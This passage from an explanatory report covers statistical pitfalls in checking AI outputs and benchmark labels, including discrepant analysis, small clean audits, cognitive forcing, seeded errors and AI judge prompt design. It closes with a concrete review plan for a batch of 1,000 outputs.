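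The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) advises against calculating a test's accuracy this way. Its *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) gives an invented example of 220 people in which the two tests agree on 211 and disagree on nine. A resolver test that is always correct agrees with the new test in eight of the nine disagreements.

| | Compared with the old test | After resolving disagreements | Compared with the truth |
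|---|---|---|---|
| New test counted as right | 211 of 220 (95.9%) | 219 of 220 (99.5%) | 212 of 220 (96.4%) |
| People with the condition whom the new test detects | 40 of 44 (90.9%) | 45 of 46 (97.8%) | 44 of 51 (86.3%) |

The resolver made no mistakes, but both tests were wrong about seven of the 211 people on whom they agreed, and nobody rechecked them. Six of the seven had the condition, which is why the new test's detection rate looks much better than it is.

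The procedure can turn a disagreement into an agreement but never the reverse, so the score can't fall. The FDA notes that even settling the disagreements by coin flip would raise it. In this example, coin flips would settle about half of the nine disagreements in the new test's favor, raising its score to 98% on average.

Hadgu (1996), in *The discrepancy in discrepant analysis*, had already objected to using the method to evaluate DNA-based tests for chlamydia, arguing that it overestimates accuracy even when the resolving test is perfect. W. C. Miller published another critique, *Bias in discrepant analysis*, in 1998. A systematic review, *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, reports that researchers typically advise against the method because its estimates are biased.

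The adjusted figure is never lower than the original, however, and it may be closer to the truth. Hawkins, Garrett and Stephenson (1999), in *Some Issues in Resolution using an Imperfect Gold Standard*, point out that errors in the established test can make a new test look worse than it is, and that resolving disagreements removes some of that bias. Researchers can't tell whether the adjusted figure is more accurate without checking some of the agreements too.

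Hawkins and colleagues therefore recommend using the resolver on a random sample of the agreements too, and weighting each group by its size. In their invented example, researchers sort 3,000 specimens into four groups by their results on two tests, then check 200 from each group. These 800 checks estimate the new test's detection rate about as precisely as 1,450 checks of unsorted specimens would. Comparing two sets of answers can save work, provided that researchers also check some of the agreements.

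Looking into disagreements can also help explain why a test fails. *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel* reports extra tests on samples where the new panel and the comparison method disagreed, but the researchers didn't use those results to recalculate the panel's performance.

A team that uses an AI judge can end up doing discrepant analysis unintentionally. Suppose a person checks only the answers that the judge rejects, and the team counts every approved answer as correct. In the example of the two equally accurate judges, the system is right 90% of the time, but it would appear to be right 92% of the time with Judge A and 96% with Judge B, which shares more of the system's mistakes. If the team switched from Judge A to Judge B, the measured accuracy would rise by four points even though the system had not changed.

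### Correcting a benchmark's answer key

Developers score models on *benchmarks*, fixed sets of questions with an answer key, and the keys often contain mistakes. Rechecking only the questions that a strong model "fails" is another form of discrepant analysis, though those questions are a natural place to look because the key may be wrong.

Suppose a model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly, but 50 labels in the answer key are wrong. The model answers 45 of those 50 questions correctly, so it loses those points. On three others, it gives the same wrong answer as the key and gains points it shouldn't have.

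| Model's answer | Label in the key | Questions | Original result | After rechecking failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 855 | Pass | Pass |
| Right | Wrong | 45 | Fail | Pass |
| Wrong | Right | 95 | Fail | Fail |
| Wrong | Wrong in the same way | 3 | Pass | Pass |
| Wrong | Wrong in a different way | 2 | Fail | Fail |

The model originally scores 858. Its developers recheck the 142 failures and correct 47 labels, and the score rises to 903. The three shared errors remain because nobody rechecks the questions the model passed.

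In this case, rechecking the failures moved the score from 42 points too low to three points too high. For someone who only wants a rough measure of this model's ability, the correction was worth making.

The remaining bias matters more when developers compare models. Suppose a second model also answers 900 questions correctly, including the three whose labels are still wrong. The corrected key marks those three answers wrong, so the model scores 897. The two models are equally accurate, but the one whose failures reviewers checked when correcting the key leads by six points.

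Rechecking failures can also take the score further from the truth. This is more likely if annotators started from labels the same model suggested, because many of the key's mistakes will then match the model's. Suppose that 30 of the 50 wrong labels match the model's mistakes, 15 are on questions it answered correctly, and five are on questions where it made a different mistake. Its original score is 915, already 15 points too high. Rechecking the failures restores the 15 points it lost to wrong labels and raises the score to 930, now 30 points too high.

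Cleaning up benchmark labels is still worthwhile, since bad labels can also hide real failures. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) revised examples from 15 popular benchmarks to produce what they call platinum benchmarks, with as few label errors and ambiguous questions as possible. They found pervasive label errors. With better labels, the leading models of early 2025 still failed some simple tasks, including maths word problems for primary-school children. A revised answer key may favour the models used to revise it if too few of their apparent successes were rechecked.

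The language-learning company Duolingo used a less extreme version of disagreement-based checking to build *WhoSaidIt*, a dataset of short texts labelled for what they reveal about the speaker, such as whether the speaker is a parent or a vegetarian. The original collection of about 195,000 texts was too large to relabel in full, so the researchers ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet on part of it and chose about two texts where the model's label differed from the old one for every text where the labels matched. Annotators then relabelled about 3,000 texts for most attributes.

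Because the sample includes agreements, it can reveal some errors that the model shared with the original annotators. But any error rate calculated from it needs weighting. Suppose a model agrees with 900 of 1,000 old labels. Annotators recheck 60 disagreements and find 30 wrong labels, then recheck 30 agreements and find one. The raw error rate is 31 in 90, or 34%. Weighting each group by its size gives an estimated 50 errors among the 100 disagreements and 30 among the 900 agreements, or 8% overall. This estimate is unstable because the single error found among the agreements accounts for 30 of the 80 errors.

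The same caution applies to the finding in *WhoSaidIt* that the original annotators had often missed about half of the texts a label applied to. The researchers measured this on the relabelled sample, which deliberately contains extra disagreements, so the annotators probably did better on the collection as a whole.

The benchmark scores also depended on which texts the researchers included. On the relabelled texts, four models had F1 scores of 0.39 to 0.44 for identifying a child speaker. Scores for this attribute rose above 0.7 when the researchers added the unsampled texts with their old labels. The sampling had left a larger share of agreements among the unsampled texts. Many of these texts were probably easy, but any errors the model shared with the old labels would also have raised its score.

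Duolingo's researchers acknowledge that it is circular to choose the sample using Claude 3.7 Sonnet and then score Claude on it. This could lower or raise Claude's score. Choosing texts on which Claude disagreed with the annotators may make the test unusually hard for it, while leaving its agreements unchecked preserves mistakes in its favour. The researchers describe the dataset as a challenging benchmark rather than an unbiased sample.

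### When an audit finds no errors

If an audit finds no errors, the correction's best single estimate is that none escaped, but this can be badly wrong when the audit is small. In the running example, 4.7% of expected outputs are wrong, so a reviewer who audits ten of them has a 62% chance of finding no errors.

A more useful question is how high the error rate could be without making a clean audit very unlikely. If a share q of outputs is wrong, the chance that k random checks all come back clean is (1 − q)^k. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest error rate that is still compatible with the audit at 95% confidence:

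q = 1 − 0.05^(1/k), or about 3/k

This approximation is known as the *rule of three*. Lijo credits it to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand and uses it to calculate how many clean checks a team needs before it can stop.

| Random checks, all clean | Highest error rate compatible with the result |
|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 200 | 1.5% |
| 352 | 0.85% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

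The checking threshold in the earlier example was 0.85%, the error rate below which a check takes more time than it saves. To support a claim that expected outputs are below that rate, a team would need 352 checks that find no errors. At about nine minutes per check, the checking model's figure for expected outputs, this would take about 53 hours. A team that stops checking expected outputs after reading 20 or 30 good ones is relying mostly on its prior belief.

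The rule applies to an ongoing stream of similar outputs. A team that only wants to clear the current batch needs fewer checks, because each check leaves one fewer output uncertain. About 265 checks that find no errors would be enough to rule out eight or more errors among the 850.

A system whose true error rate is half the threshold has only a 22% chance of producing 352 clean outputs in a row. A failed attempt therefore doesn't show that the system is above the threshold, and the team can plan a larger audit that allows for a few errors. An audit that allows one error needs about 560 checks to support the same claim, and one that allows two needs about 740. The team should fix the size of the audit in advance. If it keeps checking until the results look good enough, it gets more than one chance to pass, and the 95% confidence level no longer holds.

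The calculation also assumes that the auditor catches every error. An auditor who recognises only half of them would need twice as many clean checks, about 700, to support the same claim. No number of clean checks is enough for shared errors that the auditor would never recognise.

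## Choosing checks that do not depend on surprise

Suppose the reviewer of the 1,000 outputs can afford 200 full checks. The table compares four ways of spending them.

| How the reviewer spends 200 checks | Errors found on average | What the checks reveal about the unread outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 200 random outputs from the whole batch | 20 | A fair estimate of their error rate |
| 100 surprising, 100 random expected | 45 | A fair estimate |
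| 150 surprising, 50 random expected | 62 | A rough estimate |
| 150 surprising, 50 expected that seem slightly odd | Probably more than 62 | Nothing reliable |

Checking all 150 surprising outputs is worthwhile, since moving 50 of those checks to expected outputs would find about 18 fewer errors. The 50 random checks are the only ones that show how many errors the team is missing, and they also provide examples of errors that nobody suspected. If an auditor finds a function that ends a period one day early, the team can search the other 800 expected outputs for the same mistake. Because the random checks find only two or three errors, a team in a hurry will be tempted to drop them or use them on outputs that look odd.

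Fifty checks are too few to judge a single batch. Each error found represents 17 among the 850, and if 40 errors had escaped, about one audit in twelve would find none of them. After four similar batches, the team has 200 audited outputs, enough to tell an error rate near 5% from one near 1%.

The team should draw the 50 by random number after the reviewer has accepted the 850, and give them to someone else, who may not share the reviewer's mistakes. That person should check them as thoroughly as the reviewer checks the surprising ones. Duolingo's *WhoSaidIt* project used a similar split, in which a senior expert audited some labels at random and reviewed selected disagreements between the annotator and a language model. When a case remained ambiguous, the expert kept the annotator's label unless there was clear evidence against it, which helps limit wrongful rejections. The project did not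 test whether this was the best use of the expert's time.

An audit is failing if people postpone it near deadlines or swap the randomly selected outputs for more interesting ones. The team should also compare the error rates of the two groups, which are 40% and 4.7% in this example. If the rates converge, surprise is no longer a useful guide, and the team should move more checks to the random sample.

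### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

An auditor who reads the AI's output first may come to expect whatever it contains. To avoid this, the auditor can write down their own answer before opening the output. For a long output, it is enough to list a few requirements, such as "returns allowed on day 30, according to the policy".

This is a form of *cognitive forcing*, which means interrupting people so that they think before accepting a suggestion. Buçinca and colleagues (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested it on 199 people, who looked at photographs of meals and picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI named the right ingredient 75% of the time. In some versions, people saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. In the forcing versions, they had to choose an ingredient, wait 30 seconds, or click a button before seeing the suggestion.

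| Share who picked the right ingredient | No AI | AI shown immediately | Forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forcing undid less than half of the damage from wrong suggestions. It barely changed overall accuracy, so people must have rejected more correct suggestions too. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, and the main results combine them, so the experiment doesn't show that judging first is better than waiting. When the AI was wrong, people did best with the designs they liked and trusted least, which suggests that user satisfaction is a poor way to choose a design.

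Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, tested judging first on its own. In one experiment, 86 people decided whether two photographs showed the same man, with help from face-recognition software that was right 92.5% of the time. In one condition, they saw the software's verdict alongside the photographs. In another, they decided first and saw the verdict only if it contradicted them.

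Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the two conditions, but people who judged first agreed with more of the software's errors, about 38 out of every 100, compared with 28 when they saw the verdict from the start. In 26 of the 38 cases, they had already made the same mistake, so they received no alert. In the other 12, they had been right and then changed their minds, though they usually kept their answer when a wrong verdict contradicted it.

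This design made asymmetric scrutiny automatic, because only a disagreement led to a second look. A team can record first judgements and avoid this problem by also checking a random sample of the agreements against the source. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) shows that agreement can mislead. Overall, teams answering questions missed 3.9% of their opportunities to benefit from correct AI advice, but they missed 64.5% when one AI had confirmed their own wrong answer.

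Other studies of judging first also give mixed results. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024), people judged defendants in a simulation, and wrong AI advice did more harm when it came before their own judgement. But people who judge first can still defer to the AI later. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a study of radiography, participants judged images before and after seeing AI feedback. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong, with a fall of 9.6 points among students. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes an experiment with 373 people in which three kinds of forcing failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence.

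Recording a reviewer's first judgement may therefore be most useful for measuring how often wrong AI outputs mislead reviewers. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) used pathologists' first estimates to count the cases in which a correct estimate became wrong after a wrong AI prediction. A review team can keep the same count.

The main drawback is that the auditor has to redo much of the task. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026), people who got access to a language model late in a writing task wrote less one-sided essays than people with no access, but only when they had enough time. A team could probably find the time for 50 audited outputs but not for all 1,000. The check is failing if auditors write their first judgements after opening the output, or make them so vague that nothing could contradict them.

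### Hiding the result

Physicists have a stricter method, called *blind analysis*, which hides the result from the person checking it. Suppose an analyst is measuring the charge of the electron, and a program adds the same secret number to every value. The analyst can still look for faulty runs and correct the figure for the viscosity of air, but can't tell whether a correction brings the result closer to Millikan's. The program removes the secret number only after the analyst has settled on a method, so the analyst can't stop looking for errors just because the answer looks right.

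MacCoun and Perlmutter (2015) called for wider use of blind analysis in science. The obstacles they saw were hiding the result without hiding what the analyst needs to see, and persuading researchers to adopt a method that may make it harder to get the results they want. They also wanted researchers to test how well different forms of blinding work. According to Bayesian Spectacles' *Flexible Yet Fair*, blinding also requires at least two parties, one to disguise the data and one to design the analysis.

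A team reviewing an AI-written data analysis could shuffle the group labels and debug the code before anyone sees which group did better. Hiding the result this way would not work for the returns function, because the reviewer has to see the code to check it.

### Asking what would show the output to be wrong

An auditor can also write down what evidence would count against the output, then look for it. For the returns function, the auditor could write "a returns policy that includes day 30", which names a document they can open. "A failing test" would be less useful because the agent wrote the tests.

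In *Considering the opposite*, Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) proposed that several biases in judgement come from failing to consider possibilities that conflict with current beliefs. They asked some participants to be as fair and unbiased as possible, and told others to ask themselves whether they would have judged a study the same way if it had reached the opposite conclusion. The second instruction reduced bias more. Before accepting an expected output, a reviewer can similarly ask whether the same check would have satisfied them if the output had been surprising.

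Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer found a similar benefit when people judge a number someone else has suggested. Experts who listed arguments against the number were less influenced by it in their own estimates.

The best evidence on AI advice concerns a slightly different requirement, giving a written reason for accepting or rejecting each suggestion. In *Think Before You Accept*, Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026) gave students eight AI suggestions for improving a short research proposal. Four were sound, and four had planted flaws, such as an invented theory with fake references. About half of the 129 students in the main comparison had to write these reasons.

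| | No reason required | Reason required |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed suggestions accepted | 65% | 41% |
| Sound suggestions accepted | 81% | 86% |
| Students who accepted all eight | 31% | 16% |
| Median time, students who did not accept all eight | 2.0 minutes | 4.9 minutes |

The requirement reduced acceptance of all four kinds of flaw without making students reject sound advice more often. That is better than most forcing experiments have achieved. But the students still accepted two in five of the flawed suggestions. Half of all the suggestions were flawed, and we don't know whether people would keep writing useful reasons if only one output in 20 were wrong.

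The extra time was about 22 seconds per suggestion. At that rate, writing a reason for each of the 850 expected outputs would take about five hours, though it would probably take longer for code.

Many of the reasons students gave showed little sign of checking. Students most often justified accepting a flawed suggestion with a vague endorsement, such as "it's reasonable". Others repeated the suggestion's promised benefits, and some rejected every flawed suggestion with the same words, "Not really necessary". A team should look for copied or generic answers like these. It can also ask for specific evidence, which is easier to verify than a reason.

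More elaborate prompts have not clearly worked better. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed AI-written plans and drafts. Some had to identify the plan's assumptions, and others had to say what would happen if a step changed. People who looked for assumptions accepted fewer flawed drafts than those who considered changes, but neither group differed significantly from people with no prompt. In a model that adjusted for individual differences and tasks, the assumptions prompt was linked to lower accuracy than no prompt. This result conflicts with the paper's abstract, which recommends the assumptions prompt.

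An AI system could supply the opposing case instead. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites earlier studies in which people over-relied on an AI less when they saw explanations of why it might be wrong than when they saw explanations supporting its answer. However, the AI-written research questions in Recchia and colleagues' experiment did not make freelancers more accurate, so auditors should write their own question before reading the AI's.

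### Making each check cheaper

People are more likely to check an output if the evidence is easy to reach. *AI Watchdog* cites five experiments with 731 people in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem. A long explanation that the reviewer has to verify separately doesn't meet that condition.

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared three kinds of help with checking. They asked 162 people to judge 15 answers that an AI had supposedly extracted from articles about threatened animals. On average, 30% of the answers were wrong. One group had the full article, another the three most relevant paragraphs, and the third an AI-written explanation. The last two rows of the table are calculated from the accuracy and acceptance figures.

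| | Full article | Three paragraphs | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per correct judgement | 45.8 seconds | 33.0 seconds | 25.4 seconds |
| Accuracy | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Trust in the AI, out of 7 | 4.1 | 4.3 | 5.4 |
| Wrong answers caught | 74% | 81% | 41% |
| Correct answers rejected | 9% | 16% | 2% |

Mean accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but they made different mistakes. People with the AI explanation trusted the answers more and missed more than half of the wrong ones. People with the three paragraphs caught the most errors but rejected more correct answers.

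Average accuracy can be even more misleading when errors are rare. If these rates held for the batch of 1,000 outputs, 100 of them wrong, reviewers with AI explanations would miss about 60 errors, compared with 19 for reviewers with the paragraphs. The first group would still be more accurate overall (about 92% against 84%), because they would wrongly reject only 17 correct outputs instead of 143. A team that chose its tools by speed, accuracy and user satisfaction would choose the explanations, even though reviewers using them would miss about three times as many errors.

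The explanations may have done unusually badly because Irons and colleagues asked the model to justify each answer, including the wrong ones, although it sometimes argued against them. But Jain and colleagues also found it safer to show raters evidence than a verdict. The short extracts can leave out something important. For answers that drew on several parts of an article, people were most accurate with the full text, although its advantage over the extracts was not statistically significant. A sensible default is to show the relevant passage with a link to the full source, and to leave out the AI's explanation.

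Setting up such checks takes work, because an AI system may not provide the evidence that a specialist needs. Hugie, Irger and colleagues (2026), in *How Spatial Biologists Direct and Verify AI-Assisted Analyses*, watched ten scientists use an AI agent to analyse images of tissue. The agent produced 75 charts and images, none of them interactive. Four scientists opened their data in a separate image viewer to inspect it properly, and one of them got a working view only 24 minutes after the first failed attempt. Less patient reviewers might have accepted the static pictures.

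Cheaper checking is failing if reviewers get faster and accept more outputs while the random audit finds as many escaped errors as before.

### Seeding known errors

Auditors can't count the errors they miss, but a team can estimate the number by placing known mistakes, called *seeded errors*, among the outputs and checking how many the auditors catch. Airports do this with threat image projection, software that adds a picture of a weapon or bomb to the X-ray image of an ordinary bag and records whether the screener reports it.

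Suppose an auditor catches 12 of 20 seeded errors, or 60%. If the auditor also finds nine real errors in 200 outputs, those outputs probably contain about 15. This estimate is rough, because with only 20 seeds the true catch rate could be from 36% to 81%.

Seeding may also help reviewers stay alert. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues reported in *Nature* that people often miss targets that are rare, a tendency called the *prevalence effect*. Their participants searched cluttered images for a tool. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when only one in 100 did. As AI systems improve and errors become rarer, reviewers of their output may face the same problem.

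Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff found in 2007 that people missed far fewer rare targets when they could correct their previous answer, which suggests that many misses were hasty responses rather than failures to see the target. Later work by Wolfe and others found that people also become less willing to report a target when targets are rare. Seeding makes errors less rare, so it could raise the number of wrongful rejections along with the number of errors caught. Letting reviewers reopen a recent decision is a simpler precaution.

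A good score on seeded errors can overstate how many real errors a reviewer catches if the seeds are easier to find. Suppose a team checking emissions figures seeds invented values, catches 82% of them, the same rate as in Beck and colleagues' task, and finds nine real errors. It would estimate that there were 11 real errors in total. If the real errors were broken definitions, with a catch rate of 31%, there were probably about 29.

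Errors found in earlier audits make better seeds, because a reviewer has already accepted them once. Even these can't represent a shared error that nobody on the team has recognised.

Seeds also make errors more common than in normal work. Fifty audited outputs contain two or three real errors, so adding five seeds raises the error rate from about 5% to 13%. Auditors may then catch more of them than they usually would, especially if they know they are being tested. Adding only two seeds per batch would raise the rate to about 8%, but collecting 20 results would take ten batches.

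For the same reason, experiments with many planted errors are a poor guide to how often reviewers miss errors in practice. The review *Augmentation or erosion* describes a study in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 82% to 46% among very experienced radiologists and from 80% to 20% among inexperienced ones. The review warns against applying these figures directly to practice, partly because the AI system was simulated.

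The team must keep a list of its seeds and remove them before anyone uses the batch, because any seed left in is an error the team introduced. If auditors catch nearly all the seeds but a second auditor keeps finding real errors they missed, the seeds are too easy to spot.

### What to leave out of an AI judge's prompt

An AI judge can read all 850 expected outputs cheaply, but Shahriar and colleagues' experiment suggests that reassuring details in its prompt may sway its verdict. In *When AI Agrees Too Much*, Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues (2026) also found that how a change is presented affects whether AI reviewers judge it secure.

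A team can give the judge the output, the original request and the documents that define a correct answer, and leave out the author's name and track record, earlier verdicts, and the author's explanation of why the output is right. For the returns function, the judge needs the code and the returns policy but not a note that all the tests passed. If test results matter, the judge can run the tests.

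Withholding the information is probably safer than adding a warning, which made little difference in Lijo's experiment with an AI reviewer. But no published trial appears to have measured whether withholding it helps AI judges catch more errors. Withholding it also removes some useful evidence, since code from a careful author that has passed good tests is less likely to be wrong.

A team can test this on its own audited outputs, where it knows the right answers. It runs the judge with and without the reassuring details, then counts the errors caught and the correct outputs rejected in each run. If both numbers are higher without the details, and by the same proportion, the judge rejects more outputs but is no better at distinguishing correct ones from incorrect ones. If verdicts still change when someone rewords the request without changing its meaning, the prompt needs more work.

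The team should also require a minimum set of checks, such as opening the policy and testing each boundary, because a judge that expects good work may otherwise check nothing.

### A review plan for the batch of 1,000

This plan uses 200 full checks per batch and needs a reviewer, an auditor and an AI judge. At 20 minutes each, the checks take about 67 hours, including 17 for the audit.

1. The reviewer skims the batch and marks the surprising outputs. The AI judge then reads the rest without reassuring details, and the team adds any outputs it rejects to the surprising group. If this group grows beyond 150, the reviewer checks a random 150 of them and scales up the number of errors found. The team doesn't take checks from the audit.

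2. The team draws 50 outputs at random from those that neither the reviewer nor the judge questioned. Someone other than the auditor adds two seeded errors, based on mistakes from earlier audits, and keeps a list of them.

3. The auditor works from the request and the source documents, and writes down the answer or its main requirements before opening each output.

4. For every full check, the reviewer or auditor names one piece of evidence that would show the output to be wrong, looks for it and records what they found. Their screen shows the relevant passage or test result, with a link to the full source and no AI explanation.

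5. The team removes the seeds and estimates the total number of errors. If 850 outputs went unquestioned, each real error in the audit counts as 17. With 60 errors in the surprising group and two in the audit, the estimate is 94.

6. For each real error in the audit, someone searches the unread outputs for the same mistake. If it could happen again, they add an automated test or a rule for the AI judge.

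7. After four batches, the team combines the audits. Nine errors in 200 would mean that about 38 errors escape per batch. If each wastes ten hours, that costs more than checking every expected output, so the team should ask for more checking time. Even if the 200 audits find no errors, they should continue, because the true rate could still be as high as 1.5%.
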